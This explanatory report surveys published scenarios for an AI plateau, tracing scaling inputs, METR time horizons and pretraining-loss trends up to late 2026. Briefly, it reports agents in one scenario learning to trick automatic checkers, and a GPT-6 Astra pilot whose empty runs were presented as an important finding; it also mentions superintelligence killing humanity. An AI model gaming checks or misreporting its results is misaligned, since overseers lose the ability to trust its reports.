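# If AI Stops Improving: Plateau Scenarios and the Case for Building AGI

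## What AI can do now and what it would mean for it to stall

An AI plateau is a period of years or longer in which the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems stay close to one level. No plateau is under way in December 2026, but governments, think tanks and researchers have sketched futures that include one. Chips, data, electricity or money could run short, or governments or developers could decide to stop. Some people argue for building more capable AI despite its dangers because they fear that civilisation would eventually stop advancing without it. The strength of that argument depends heavily on what has stalled, why, and for how long.

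### The state of AI in December 2026

The leading systems are large language models. Developers train them first to predict text and then, by trial and error, on problems whose answers a computer can check. Much of the serious work now goes to agents, which are programs in which the model works through a task in many steps, writing code, running it, reading the result and trying again.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, produces the best-known measure of what agents can do. It pays skilled professionals to carry out a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then gives each task to an AI agent six times. The last step, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out, is to fit a curve that links the agent's chance of success to the time t that a human expert needs:

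P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log t))

METR estimates a and b separately for each agent. The "50% time horizon" is the value of t at which the curve crosses one half, where log t = a/b. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent can run, and agents usually finish several times faster than people do. GPT-5, an OpenAI model of 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from professionals who are as new to each task as a new hire would be, so someone who already knew the code would be quicker.

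METR published new measurements of AI capabilities on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by September the company had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks of up to a few days under human direction. AI has also solved a mathematical problem that human experts had left open since the late 1970s. In November 2026, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog that Anthropic and then OpenAI had released AI-written proofs that month of VP ≠ VNP,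 an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP.

AI models are weak at tasks that require judgement. In one of METR's new tests, models designed evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also fell short of people at grading philosophical arguments. The research group Epoch AI tried six leading models on tasks from its own daily work, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none met the standard it sets for employees. Even within software, performance is uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports, from OpenAI's figures, that agents at the company handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the process of running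 a finished model.

This pattern plausibly arises because trial-and-error training needs a signal of success. A computer can supply that signal much more easily for a proof or a program than for a choice of research direction, which may take years to judge. Much of the dispute over whether AI could stall is about whether that gap will close.

### AGI, superintelligence and existential catastrophe

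Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most of the cognitive work people do, at least as well as they do. The AI systems of December 2026 are not AGI by this definition. They outperform experts on many tasks with checkable answers but do worse than competent employees on much other cognitive work.

Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every field. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes similar levels of capability. On one of its trajectories, AI matches most humans at most cognitive tasks by 2030, which is roughly AGI, and on the steepest it outperforms human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

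An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could overthrow would count, even if everyone survived its arrival. AI could cause such a catastrophe mainly through superintelligence. *Five Worlds of AI*, a 2023 post by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, gives the name "Paperclipalypse" to a future in which superintelligent AIs, hostile or indifferent to people, drive them extinct as a by-product of pursuing something else. The name comes from a stock example, an AI bent on making paperclips. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of this outcome, objected in a comment under the post that the goal need not be single or strange. An AI with thousands of desires would be just as deadly if some of them used up all available resources and none required living humans.

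### Four published scenarios

Aaronson and Barak's list of five worlds also includes the mildest one, "AI-Fizzle", in which AI "runs out of steam" fairly soon. Three later scenarios are similar. "Progress Stalls" is the lowest of four paths in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, which Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) wrote for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation for economic policy. "Slow Burn" is one of the Government Office for Science's five scenarios. "Plateau" is the first scenario in *The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels. All four describe AI that disappoints, but they specify different things about it.

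| Scenario | What stays fixed | What may vary | Why AI stalls or slows | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle (Aaronson and Barak) | Impact, well below that of the industrial or computer revolution | Capability | Costs that outrun performance; possibly politics | Open |
| Progress Stalls (Hobbs and colleagues) | Capability, at about the 2025 level | Adoption, investment, public attitudes | Technical limits, lost investment, public caution, policy | To 2030 |
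| Slow Burn (Government Office for Science) | Slower growth in capability, with low adoption | The course after 2030 | Too little computing power, limits of present designs, scarce data | Slowdown after 2028 |
| Plateau (CFG) | No reliable general-purpose agents up to 2027 | Narrow tools, small models, what follows | Lack of good data, weak agents, lack of funding | To 2029 |

Hobbs and colleagues give the clearest definition of a stall. They score AI on nine abilities, including language, problem solving, creativity and physical manipulation, on a scale where 5 is about human level. The leading systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on every ability. In the Progress Stalls scenario, all nine scores are unchanged in 2030, though firms keep building applications and people keep adopting them. The systems of 2030 do in minutes what takes a person hours, but they still invent facts, lose track of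 what they are doing on long tasks, and need someone to write detailed instructions and check the output.

The UK Government Office for Science's Slow Burn scenario describes a slowdown in AI progress rather than a stall. The office scores each of its scenarios from 1 to 5 on six dimensions, and Slow Burn gets a 1 for capability. But the office says that even a 1 means systems "substantially more capable than those available today". By 2030 in Slow Burn, AI writes nearly all code, works as well as a competent human assistant on well-scoped tasks, and has some basic ability to learn on the job. If a plateau follows, it will be above the level of 2026, so readers who take Slow Burn to mean that AI stays as it is now will underestimate what AI can do in it.

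CFG describes a dated scenario in which developers use up the high-quality text on the internet. They then train agents against automatic checkers, but the agents learn to trick the checkers instead of mastering the work. A trade war and a weak economy leave little funding for new data centres. In 2027 the leading company bets on one last enormous training run, and the scenario splits into two branches, depending on whether the run succeeds.

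Aaronson and Barak, the OECD team and the British office all decline to assign probabilities to their scenarios, so the scenarios are not forecasts and are most useful as definitions. Those definitions differ in three places.

### Capability that stops rising, or impact that stays small

AI-Fizzle is a scenario about AI's impact, while Progress Stalls is about its capability. For AI-Fizzle, Aaronson and Barak imagine, for instance, that the cost of reliable AI rises so much that humans remain cheaper for most jobs. AI could then keep improving in the laboratory and still have less impact than expected. Under Progress Stalls, AI could have a large impact even though its capabilities stall.

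The British scenarios show that similar AI capabilities could lead to either a quiet decade or a turbulent one. The Government Office for Science gives "Open Frontier", another of its five futures, the same capability score as Slow Burn, but in Open Frontier cheap, freely downloadable models spread widely. Adoption rises from 1 to about 3, many more workers lose their jobs, and security drops from 4 to 2 because criminals also have the models.

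It no longer seems far-fetched that AI could keep proving theorems that defeated mathematicians for decades while economic output hardly changes. This would be a stall under the impact test but not under the capability test, since the best systems would still be improving. The capability test is better for this report's purposes because economists and safety researchers both need to know what AI can do before they can say what follows. An AI that proves hard theorems without affecting output may affect it later, or may be dangerous without ever having been profitable.

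Two historical comparisons show the difference between a stall in capability and a stall in use. Hobbs and colleagues compare their Progress Stalls scenario to passenger aircraft. Cruising speeds rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then stayed at about 500 knots, because drag increases sharply near the speed of sound. Capability stopped improving, at least on that measure, but air travel still became an ordinary part of life for hundreds of millions of people. Aaronson and Barak compare their AI-Fizzle scenario to nuclear power, which once seemed to promise limitless energy but decades later has fulfilled only part of that promise. Its use stayed limited even though reactors kept improving.

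Neither comparison fits AI completely. AI has many abilities that can stall separately, whereas speed is a single number. AI agents also already do some of the work of AI research, while an airliner does not help design the next one. A METR study of November 2026 suggested that these agents might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, as Newsroom America notes.

This last point matters for a second awkward case, in which general ability stalls while narrow tools improve. Hobbs and colleagues treat it as a variant of Progress Stalls called "AI as a Narrow Tool", in which the score for problem solving rises from 2 to 3 and the other eight do not change. Developers get better coding assistants, theorem provers and aids to medical diagnosis, but no system that can string tasks together towards a larger goal. In CFG's Plateau, engineers similarly learn to compress the best models until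 they run on a phone, so the same ability becomes cheaper and more widespread even though the best models become no more capable.

Both of these seem to count as plateaus, because AGI is a matter of breadth, and breadth has stopped growing. They may be unstable, though. If AI keeps getting better at writing AI software, it could help its developers restart general progress. That is less likely if the improvement is in a skill such as materials design.

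### A ceiling or a chosen halt

A ceiling is a plateau that nobody chose. It can result from technical limits or from a shortage of money, chips, energy or data. A chosen halt is a plateau caused by governments or developers deciding to stop.

The published scenarios mostly blur the difference between a ceiling and a chosen halt. Hobbs and colleagues list exhausted methods and a loss of investors as possible causes of their Progress Stalls scenario, alongside public caution and policy that stalls development "deliberately or unintentionally". The cause hardly matters for their purpose, which is to help governments prepare for a given level of AI in 2030. It matters very much to anyone asking whether AGI should be built, because that is a practical choice only under a chosen halt. Under a ceiling, nobody can build it, at least for the time being.

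A technical limit also binds every laboratory, including secret ones, whereas an agreement to stop binds only those who keep it and so needs inspection and enforcement. The technical limit ends when someone has a new idea or finds the money to get past it, while the agreed halt ends when a government changes its mind or someone cheats. By then, chips may have been getting cheaper for years, and the forbidden step may have become easier to take.

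Some cases are close to the line between a ceiling and a halt. In Open Frontier, war and rivalry between states disrupt the supply of chips, and progress slows. This is a ceiling because none of the governments' decisions was a decision to stop AI. An energy law that unintentionally makes large training runs unaffordable is also a ceiling. Parliament could repeal it quickly, so not every ceiling is harder to undo than a halt.

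Many people would say that nuclear power's promise went unrealised more for social and political reasons than technical ones, which leads Aaronson and Barak to wonder whether AI could also fizzle "by political fiat". They leave the question open. Passenger aircraft stopped getting faster because of both physical limits and human choices. Concorde carried paying passengers at about twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but physics made supersonic travel expensive and loud, and airlines, regulators and people living under the flight paths decided that it was not worth having. Real plateaus may often be mixed in this way, with a natural limit making further progress more expensive and people deciding not to pay for it.

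None of the four scenarios describes a deliberate halt in any detail. The Government Office for Science intentionally leaves out action by the British government because ministries are meant to use the scenarios to test their own policies. In CFG's scenario, governments ban only the publication of large models' inner workings, and they do so after the plateau has ended.

### A pause or a permanent end

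The wiki of the online forum LessWrong defines AI-Fizzle as futures in which "transformative" AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution, is never created. Aaronson and Barak use the term less strictly, allowing that humanity could move from one of their worlds to another over time. They compare highly profitable AI to nuclear fusion, which always seems to be a couple of decades off, though a very long delay does not mean that a technology is impossible.

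The other scenarios describe pauses, or end too early to show whether progress has stopped for good. Progress Stalls ends in 2030. For Slow Burn, the Government Office for Science adds an outlook to 2040 in which developers keep looking for fundamentally new designs and may find one, which would surprise institutions that had got used to slow progress. CFG's Plateau has two endings. In one, the last great training run disappoints, investors flee, and AI becomes a cheap and useful tool. In the other, the run works, and the plateau ends after a year or two. Within four months a rival has matched the new system and released it for anyone to download, and by early 2028 criminals are using altered copies to hack companies and city governments.

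Five years without progress could mean that AI has reached a permanent limit, or that it is five years into a six-year pause. AI research went through "winters" in the 1970s and the late 1980s, when funding and confidence collapsed, and both ended. So even good evidence of a plateau is not by itself evidence that AGI will never come. Anyone who claims a plateau is permanent needs a separate argument, such as a proof that some ability is out of reach for machines, or a reason to think that a ban would hold for centuries.

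The definition measures a stall in years because a gap of a few months between major releases would mean very little. METR's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold in a year, so a single year without progress would leave it at about a tenth of its trend value, which people would certainly notice.

### Stagnation of a whole civilisation

The stagnation that worries philosophers is a lasting near-stop of technological and economic progress across civilisation. An AI plateau is much smaller. Airliners have flown at the same speed since about 1960, while biologists learned to read and edit genomes and engineers put a computer in most people's pockets. In CFG's gentler ending, too, new companies appear during the AI winter and solve practical problems with existing models.

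Stalled AI would lead to a stalled civilisation only if the plateau lasted and human research stalled too, perhaps because ideas get harder to find or because there are fewer young people to look for them. The economy could also stagnate without an AI plateau. In the theorem-proving case above, AI improves every year while output stays flat, which would be economic stagnation if it went on for long enough.

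### The level that keeps moving

What it means for AI to stay "as it is today" depends on the date. The Progress Stalls scenario is a good test because Hobbs and colleagues define it with numbers, using information up to October 2025 in a paper the OECD published in February 2026. They took the length of software task that AI could complete in half of its attempts, according to METR's 2025 data, and doubled it to allow for some growth. The result was tasks that take a person about four hours, and in their scenario AI's limit is still four hours in mid-2030.

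By then AI had already passed the level at which progress stops in the OECD scenario. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) recounts that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model that METR measured in December 2025, managed tasks of about five hours, and that its successor, Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours two and a half months later. Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in January that the record at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. The working week that METR found in November is close to 40 hours and about ten times the level in the OECD scenario.

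These numbers are highly uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warned in May that readings above 16 hours were unreliable on the tasks it then had. Of the 31 long tasks in that set, only five had measured human times, and the rest were estimates (METR, 2026). The November update added much longer tasks, partly for this reason. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Even so, the OECD's frozen level is out of date on any reasonable reading of METR's data, because the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6 is above four hours, and a 40-hour week divided by 2.3 is still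 more than 17 hours.

It is harder to say how much more capable the new systems are, because equal multiples of task length do not always add equal difficulty. The statistician Fithian (2026) shows this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty for AI barely rises as tasks go from about 2 to 30 minutes of human time, but outside that range it rises steadily with each doubling of task length. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours. This makes some of the early growth less impressive. The Government Office for Science cites a climb from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, and nearly three of the seven or so doublings in it fell within the easier range. The climb from four hours to a week is entirely outside that range.

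A more basic objection is that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares an estimate of METR's horizon, set at 80% success rather than 50%, with data that OpenAI and Google have released on their own staff's use of AI. The benchmark trend implied a horizon of 26.7 hours at the start of September 2026. That is 133 times the roughly 12 minutes he derives from OpenAI's data and 177 times the roughly 9 minutes he derives from Google's. His benchmark figure is extrapolated from another index rather than measured, so the exact ratios are somewhat doubtful, but the gap is real. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. That is close to METR's 50% standard, and it sounds a lot like the level at which AI stalls in the OECD scenario.

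AI has improved since 2025. The OECD's four-hour figure came from METR's tidy tasks, and on those tasks the figure has since grown about tenfold. On messy work, the 2025 systems would presumably have scored far lower than current systems do. "Today's level" is therefore meaningful only with a date and a measure. Scenarios can also become outdated, so a plateau at the level of 2025 systems is no longer possible now that AI has passed it.

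Parts of the Slow Burn scenario have also come true early. In it, the AI of 2030 speeds up AI research without fully automating it and struggles with open-ended tasks. METR (2026) reached a similar view of Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model it tested in September 2026. It judged the model a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers, but unlikely to be able to automate AI research completely. If a plateau began this winter, AI could already do a week of well-specified programming and prove theorems that people could not, but it would still need people to tell it which problems are worth working on.

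## Whether AI could stay near its present level

AI has improved because developers have kept increasing a few inputs: chips, electricity, money, training data and better methods. Progress could stall if one of these ran short and nothing replaced it, or if adding more stopped making AI more generally capable. In late 2026, some of the inputs were under strain, especially money and electricity, but most measures of capability were still rising fast.

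### How much each input contributes

Researchers often combine the inputs into one quantity, effective compute. It is the computing power that goes into training a model (C) multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms (A):

E = C × A

If a new training method reaches the same performance with half the computing power, A doubles, and the developer gains as much as it would from doubling its chips. Capability tends to rise by a similar step each time E grows by a given factor, so growth rates matter more than absolute amounts.

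The OECD's scenario paper has the figures needed to estimate what would happen if spending stopped growing. Hobbs and colleagues estimate that C grew a little over fourfold a year. Spending on that computing power grew 2.8-fold a year, so a dollar bought about 1.4 times as much each year (4 ÷ 2.8). The computing power required for a fixed level of performance halved every eight months, so A grew by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, a year. Multiplying the growth rates of C and A gives about 11-fold a year for E.

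If spending on training stays level from now on, C still grows 1.4-fold a year because chips get cheaper, and E grows fourfold if A keeps its pace. Equal steps in capability correspond to equal steps in the logarithm of E, so capability would grow at log 4 ÷ log 11.3, or 58%, of its old pace. Epoch AI's capabilities index merges results from many benchmarks into one score. The best score had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to a data insight that Epoch published in September 2026. If the index follows the logarithm of E, a spending freeze would cut that to about 8 points a year.

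| Case | Yearly growth of C | Yearly growth of A | Yearly growth of E | Index points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past trend | 4.0× | 2.8× | 11.3× | 14 |
| Spending levels off | 1.4× | 2.8× | 4.0× | 8 |
| Spending levels off, algorithms improve at half the pace | 1.4× | 1.7× | 2.4× | 5 |
| Spending levels off, algorithms stop improving | 1.4× | 1.0× | 1.4× | 2 |

The case with slower algorithmic progress matters because researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which need chips. How strongly algorithmic progress depends on compute is one of the main unknowns in the subject.

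These estimates are rough, because the growth rates come from periods that ended between 2023 and 2025 and newer training methods have changed how much capability a given amount of computing power produces. But the example suggests that a spending freeze would slow AI considerably without stopping it. Progress nearly plateaus only when algorithms stop improving as well.

### Chips, electricity and investors

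The computing capacity that chip manufacturers add each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter. Even if these additions stopped growing, total capacity would not level off at once. When additions grow 2.5-fold a year, the latest year's additions make up 60% of all existing capacity. Adding the same amount each year would then expand the total by 60% in the first year, 38% in the second and 27% in the third, if no chips were retired.

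Electricity is harder to add quickly. The power used to train a leading model grew 2.3-fold a year from 2011 to 2025. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that power will begin to limit training runs around 2030, when the largest could use 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

Local opposition could bring that limit forward. Linford (2026) reports in *AI data center limits pass as voters reshape the buildout* that American voters approved about 38 of 44 proposed limits on data centres in November 2026, and that Goldman Sachs warned temporary bans could affect 45% of the country's planned capacity. By Epoch's count, about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, so delays there matter a great deal. A shortage caused by such delays would count as a ceiling rather than a chosen halt.

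Money could run out first. The largest technology companies long paid for data centres out of profits but now increasingly borrow. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) reports that construction has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning their operations no longer bring in enough cash to cover their investment. Reuters's *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) reports that the biggest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank of England warned that share prices depended on AI delivering the profits investors expected.

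A company that borrows has to keep persuading lenders. If AI revenue disappoints, lenders charge more, builders cancel sites, and the next training run is smaller than planned. The resulting model improves less on its predecessor, so customers have less reason to pay for it and lenders have another reason to hold back. Investors can also change their minds quickly. Linford (2026) notes in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* that the Nasdaq 100 share index lost about $1.8 trillion after the data-centre votes.

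A financial crash is probably the most realistic cause of a plateau, because it requires no technical limit. It is also the easiest to reverse, since the chips would still exist, laboratories with cash could buy or rent them cheaply, and researchers could go on improving algorithms.

### Data, ideas and skills that do not spread

The datasets used to train leading models have grown 2.6-fold a year since 2010, much faster than people write good text. Developers can fill the gap with synthetic data, which models generate and then verify. Hobbs and colleagues think this will allow datasets to keep growing until about 2030. Verification is essential because a model that trains on unfiltered AI-written text from the web may copy its predecessors' errors and get worse.

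Researchers could also run out of new ideas. In the OECD's milder "Progress Slows" scenario, AI resembles antibiotic discovery, in which chemists found many new drugs from the 1940s to the 1960s and far fewer once they had exhausted the easy methods. Deep learning may likewise have no advances left to find that compare with reasoning models or the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Some algorithms also show their advantage only at large scale, so a shortage of chips could make better ones harder to find.

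Weak transfer between skills would limit progress in a different way. In reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, a model gets better at the tasks an automatic checker covers, and improves at other tasks only if the skill carries over. Hobbs and colleagues judged in 2025 that gains from this training carried over less well than gains from pretraining, the earlier text-prediction stage. If transfer is weak, developers could spend without limit and get models that are superb at mathematics but no better at running a project.

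### The OECD's reasons for and against a stall

Hobbs and colleagues give several reasons why progress might stall. Larger models were already bringing weaker gains than developers had hoped. Reasoning skills might not spread beyond mathematics and coding, and developers might struggle to keep scaling up reasoning training after 2026, when it would take up nearly their whole training budgets. Chips and data could run short early, new algorithms might not appear, and AI might not make programmers or anyone else more productive.

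But they also expect researchers to find at least some new algorithms by 2030, as researchers always have, and think that even disappointing returns from scale would still improve AI. Both points are modest, but they count strongly against a complete stall.

### Pretraining did stall, for a while

The clearest evidence on scaling appeared in November 2026, when Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of pretraining loss. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) proposes loss as a common measure of AI progress. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to compute it. The model is shown a text and gives a probability to each word or word fragment that actually comes next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, so a lower loss means better prediction. Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026)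 reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's test, GPT-4 about 0.91 and the newest models below 0.8. A score of 0.99 means that the model gave the correct next fragment a typical probability of 37%, while a score of 0.76 corresponds to 47%.

OpenAI's curve was nearly flat for almost three years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little. People who said in 2025 that scaling was disappointing were therefore right about pretraining, at least at OpenAI. Some concluded that the whole field was levelling off. EDUCAUSE's *An AI Plateau?* (2025), written soon after GPT-5 came out, suggested that language models might be a "plateau technology" because of their weak reasoning and energy use.

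That wider conclusion was wrong even for the flat years. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. One source of progress had run out, and developers found another. Given this precedent, a sceptic who correctly identifies a limit still has to show that nobody can get round it.

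Progress in pretraining then recovered. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Anthropic's loss has also been falling, according to the curve that its chief science officer published in December (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

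The sudden improvement may reflect OpenAI catching up after a delay. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied its accumulated research and spare computing power at once. If so, the steep line will flatten. The measurement may also be at fault. Mowshowitz mentions that OpenAI's test set is small, that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact, and that between GPT-4 and GPT-4o the company changed how it divides text into fragments.

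The fast decline in loss has to end fairly soon. At 0.156 a year, the loss would fall from 0.76 to zero in less than five years, and a loss of zero would mean predicting every fragment with certainty. No model can do that, because programmers make arbitrary choices, such as what to call a variable. So pretraining loss has a floor above zero, although it is hard to say how much a model could do before reaching it. Small changes in loss seem to make a large difference to what a model can do. Huxiu's summary of Pachocki's post associates a loss of about 0.76 with a steady run of original results in mathematics, and raises the possibility of another jump in ability between 0.68 and 0.70.

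### Whether reinforcement learning was a one-off

AI has not levelled off on broader measures either. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's index in November 2026, five points above the previous record. That gain is about four months of progress at the recent rate, and more than the trend predicted. Bogaart and colleagues warn that the score is "just one data point".

The trend was faster than the one before it, and the reason is uncertain. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a LessWrong thread with new entries in November 2026, separates Epoch's data by company. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025, but neither company has sped up twice. Both jumps could have come from adopting large-scale reinforcement learning, which a company can do only once.

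*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a 2025 LessWrong post, made a similar prediction about METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete half the time. It suggested that the horizon was growing faster only because reinforcement learning was catching up with pretraining in scale. After that, the old trend would resume, with the horizon less than a year ahead of where that trend would have put it. So far the old trend has not resumed. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, put the doubling time at about 3.5 months, down from seven, and in November it was still about 3.6. The OECD's worry that reinforcement learning would run into its own limits after 2026 has not come true yet either, but 2026 is not over.

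These measures are not independent. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares Epoch's index to IQ, where the size of a point depends on assumptions in the statistical model. It also suggests that one measurement artefact could explain why the index and the time horizon both sped up in 2024. The measures also sometimes disagree. In 2026, OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its trend while Epoch's index and METR's own did not. To explain the gap, METR researchers have suggested that models differ in how well they use long outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). It is therefore quite uncertain whether AI progress is speeding up, but much more certain that AI is still improving.

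### Work that a computer cannot grade

The more serious possibility is that AI is improving only where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* hints at this. Progress sped up on other metrics when reasoning models arrived, but not on WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers had not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at that sort of task. Scores on WeirdML V2 kept rising at the old rate, so the extra gains did not spread to it, but the underlying progress continued.

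Freelance work is a better test, since the jobs are real and people judge the results. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on 240 paid projects from 23 fields and measured how often their output was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026), and two other leading models scored about 21%. This sixteenfold rise in the top score is hard to explain if skills did not spread beyond mathematics and coding.

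Freelance jobs come with a written brief, so someone has already decided what is wanted. Epoch AI's test on its own office work leaves more of those decisions to the model. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models by the standards Epoch applies to its staff, where 100% means that a person could safely hand the task over. The best models scored 65% in October. One failure came in a pilot experiment, where GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to answer that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then reported the empty runs as an important finding about those models.

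Hong reports that all six models in Epoch's November round also fell short on every task. They tended to settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. This is a problem for training as well as office work, because developers would like to use AI models as graders in fields without automatic checkers, and a model that cannot recognise better work will grade poorly.

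However, there are two reasons not to read the result as a plateau. Fable 5.2 scored about 82%, 17 points above GPT-6.2 Astra, so the leading score rose a lot in a few weeks if the two rounds are comparable. Epoch had also dropped a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, and when a test drops tasks that AI has mastered, those left will tend to be ones it hasn't. Still, 82% falls short of the standard, and the remaining part may be the hardest.

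Progress is uneven even among subjects where answers can be checked. Lee splits Epoch's index by field in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* and finds that Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software, behind Fable 5.1 at 167.

### AI as a source of new ideas

If human researchers run out of algorithmic ideas, AI might supply more. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models are good at choosing experiments. The model being tested describes an experiment, a separate coding agent (the same one in every run) carries it out on a single chip, and the model reads the report and decides what to try next, for up to 40 hours of computing time. The eight tasks include selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. At least two of 24 recruited human experts attempted each task under the same conditions,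 and the best attempt served as the baseline.

The score, or multiplier, is the computing time the best expert needs to reach a result divided by the computing time a model needs. If the expert needs 20 hours and the model needs 10, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. This is relevant to the growth rates in the table above because a laboratory whose chip supply has stopped growing can get more algorithmic progress from the chips it has if AI wastes fewer experiments.

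The same study contains evidence on the other side. AI is reaching good answers much sooner, but the quality of its final results, ignoring the time taken, has doubled only every 14.6 months and is not accelerating. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose tasks that give quick feedback and are easy to verify. They gave the models the problems to solve, so they did not test the ability to decide which problems are worth solving, which they count as part of research taste.

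The OECD team had mixed evidence on whether AI helps programmers. Controlled trials found speed gains of 26% and 30%, but another found that experienced developers became about 20% slower while believing they had become faster. The evidence had changed by November 2026, when METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their past rate. AI's help with research is one of several explanations for this faster improvement, and nostalgebraist offers another.

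Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that AI labour has roughly doubled the speed of research. Some economists had expected a shortage of chips for experiments to cancel out any gain from extra researchers, and Davidson concludes that the doubling rules out the strongest versions of that view. A shortage could still limit the gains later, when there is far more AI labour for each chip, and Davidson considers this version more plausible.

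### The sceptics' case

Not all of the best-known sceptics predict a plateau. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy even if its capabilities keep improving. They also argue that AI will be slow to gain some capabilities, because much of what a good employee knows is unwritten and AI can learn it only by doing the job. Where mistakes are dangerous, organisations will allow this only slowly. They think some other tasks leave little room for improvement. Election results, for example, depend partly on chance, so no forecaster, however intelligent, can do much better than the best people.

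Yann LeCun, who left Meta in late 2025 to found a company, thinks language models are the wrong design. He wants systems that learn how the physical world behaves, largely from video, and plan by predicting the results of their actions. One of his arguments is that if a model has a probability e of going irrecoverably wrong at each step, its chance of completing n steps is (1 − e)^n, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. With an error rate of 1%, the chance falls to half after 69 steps.

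The formula is correct, but it does not imply a fixed limit on task length. The chance of success falls to one half after about 0.69/e steps, where e is the error rate per step, so a tenfold lower error rate allows tasks ten times as long. METR's horizon has grown about tenfold a year, as it would if e fell tenfold a year. Agents can also notice a mistake and go back, so not every mistake is irrecoverable. LeCun's argument would lead to a plateau only if e could not fall below some level.

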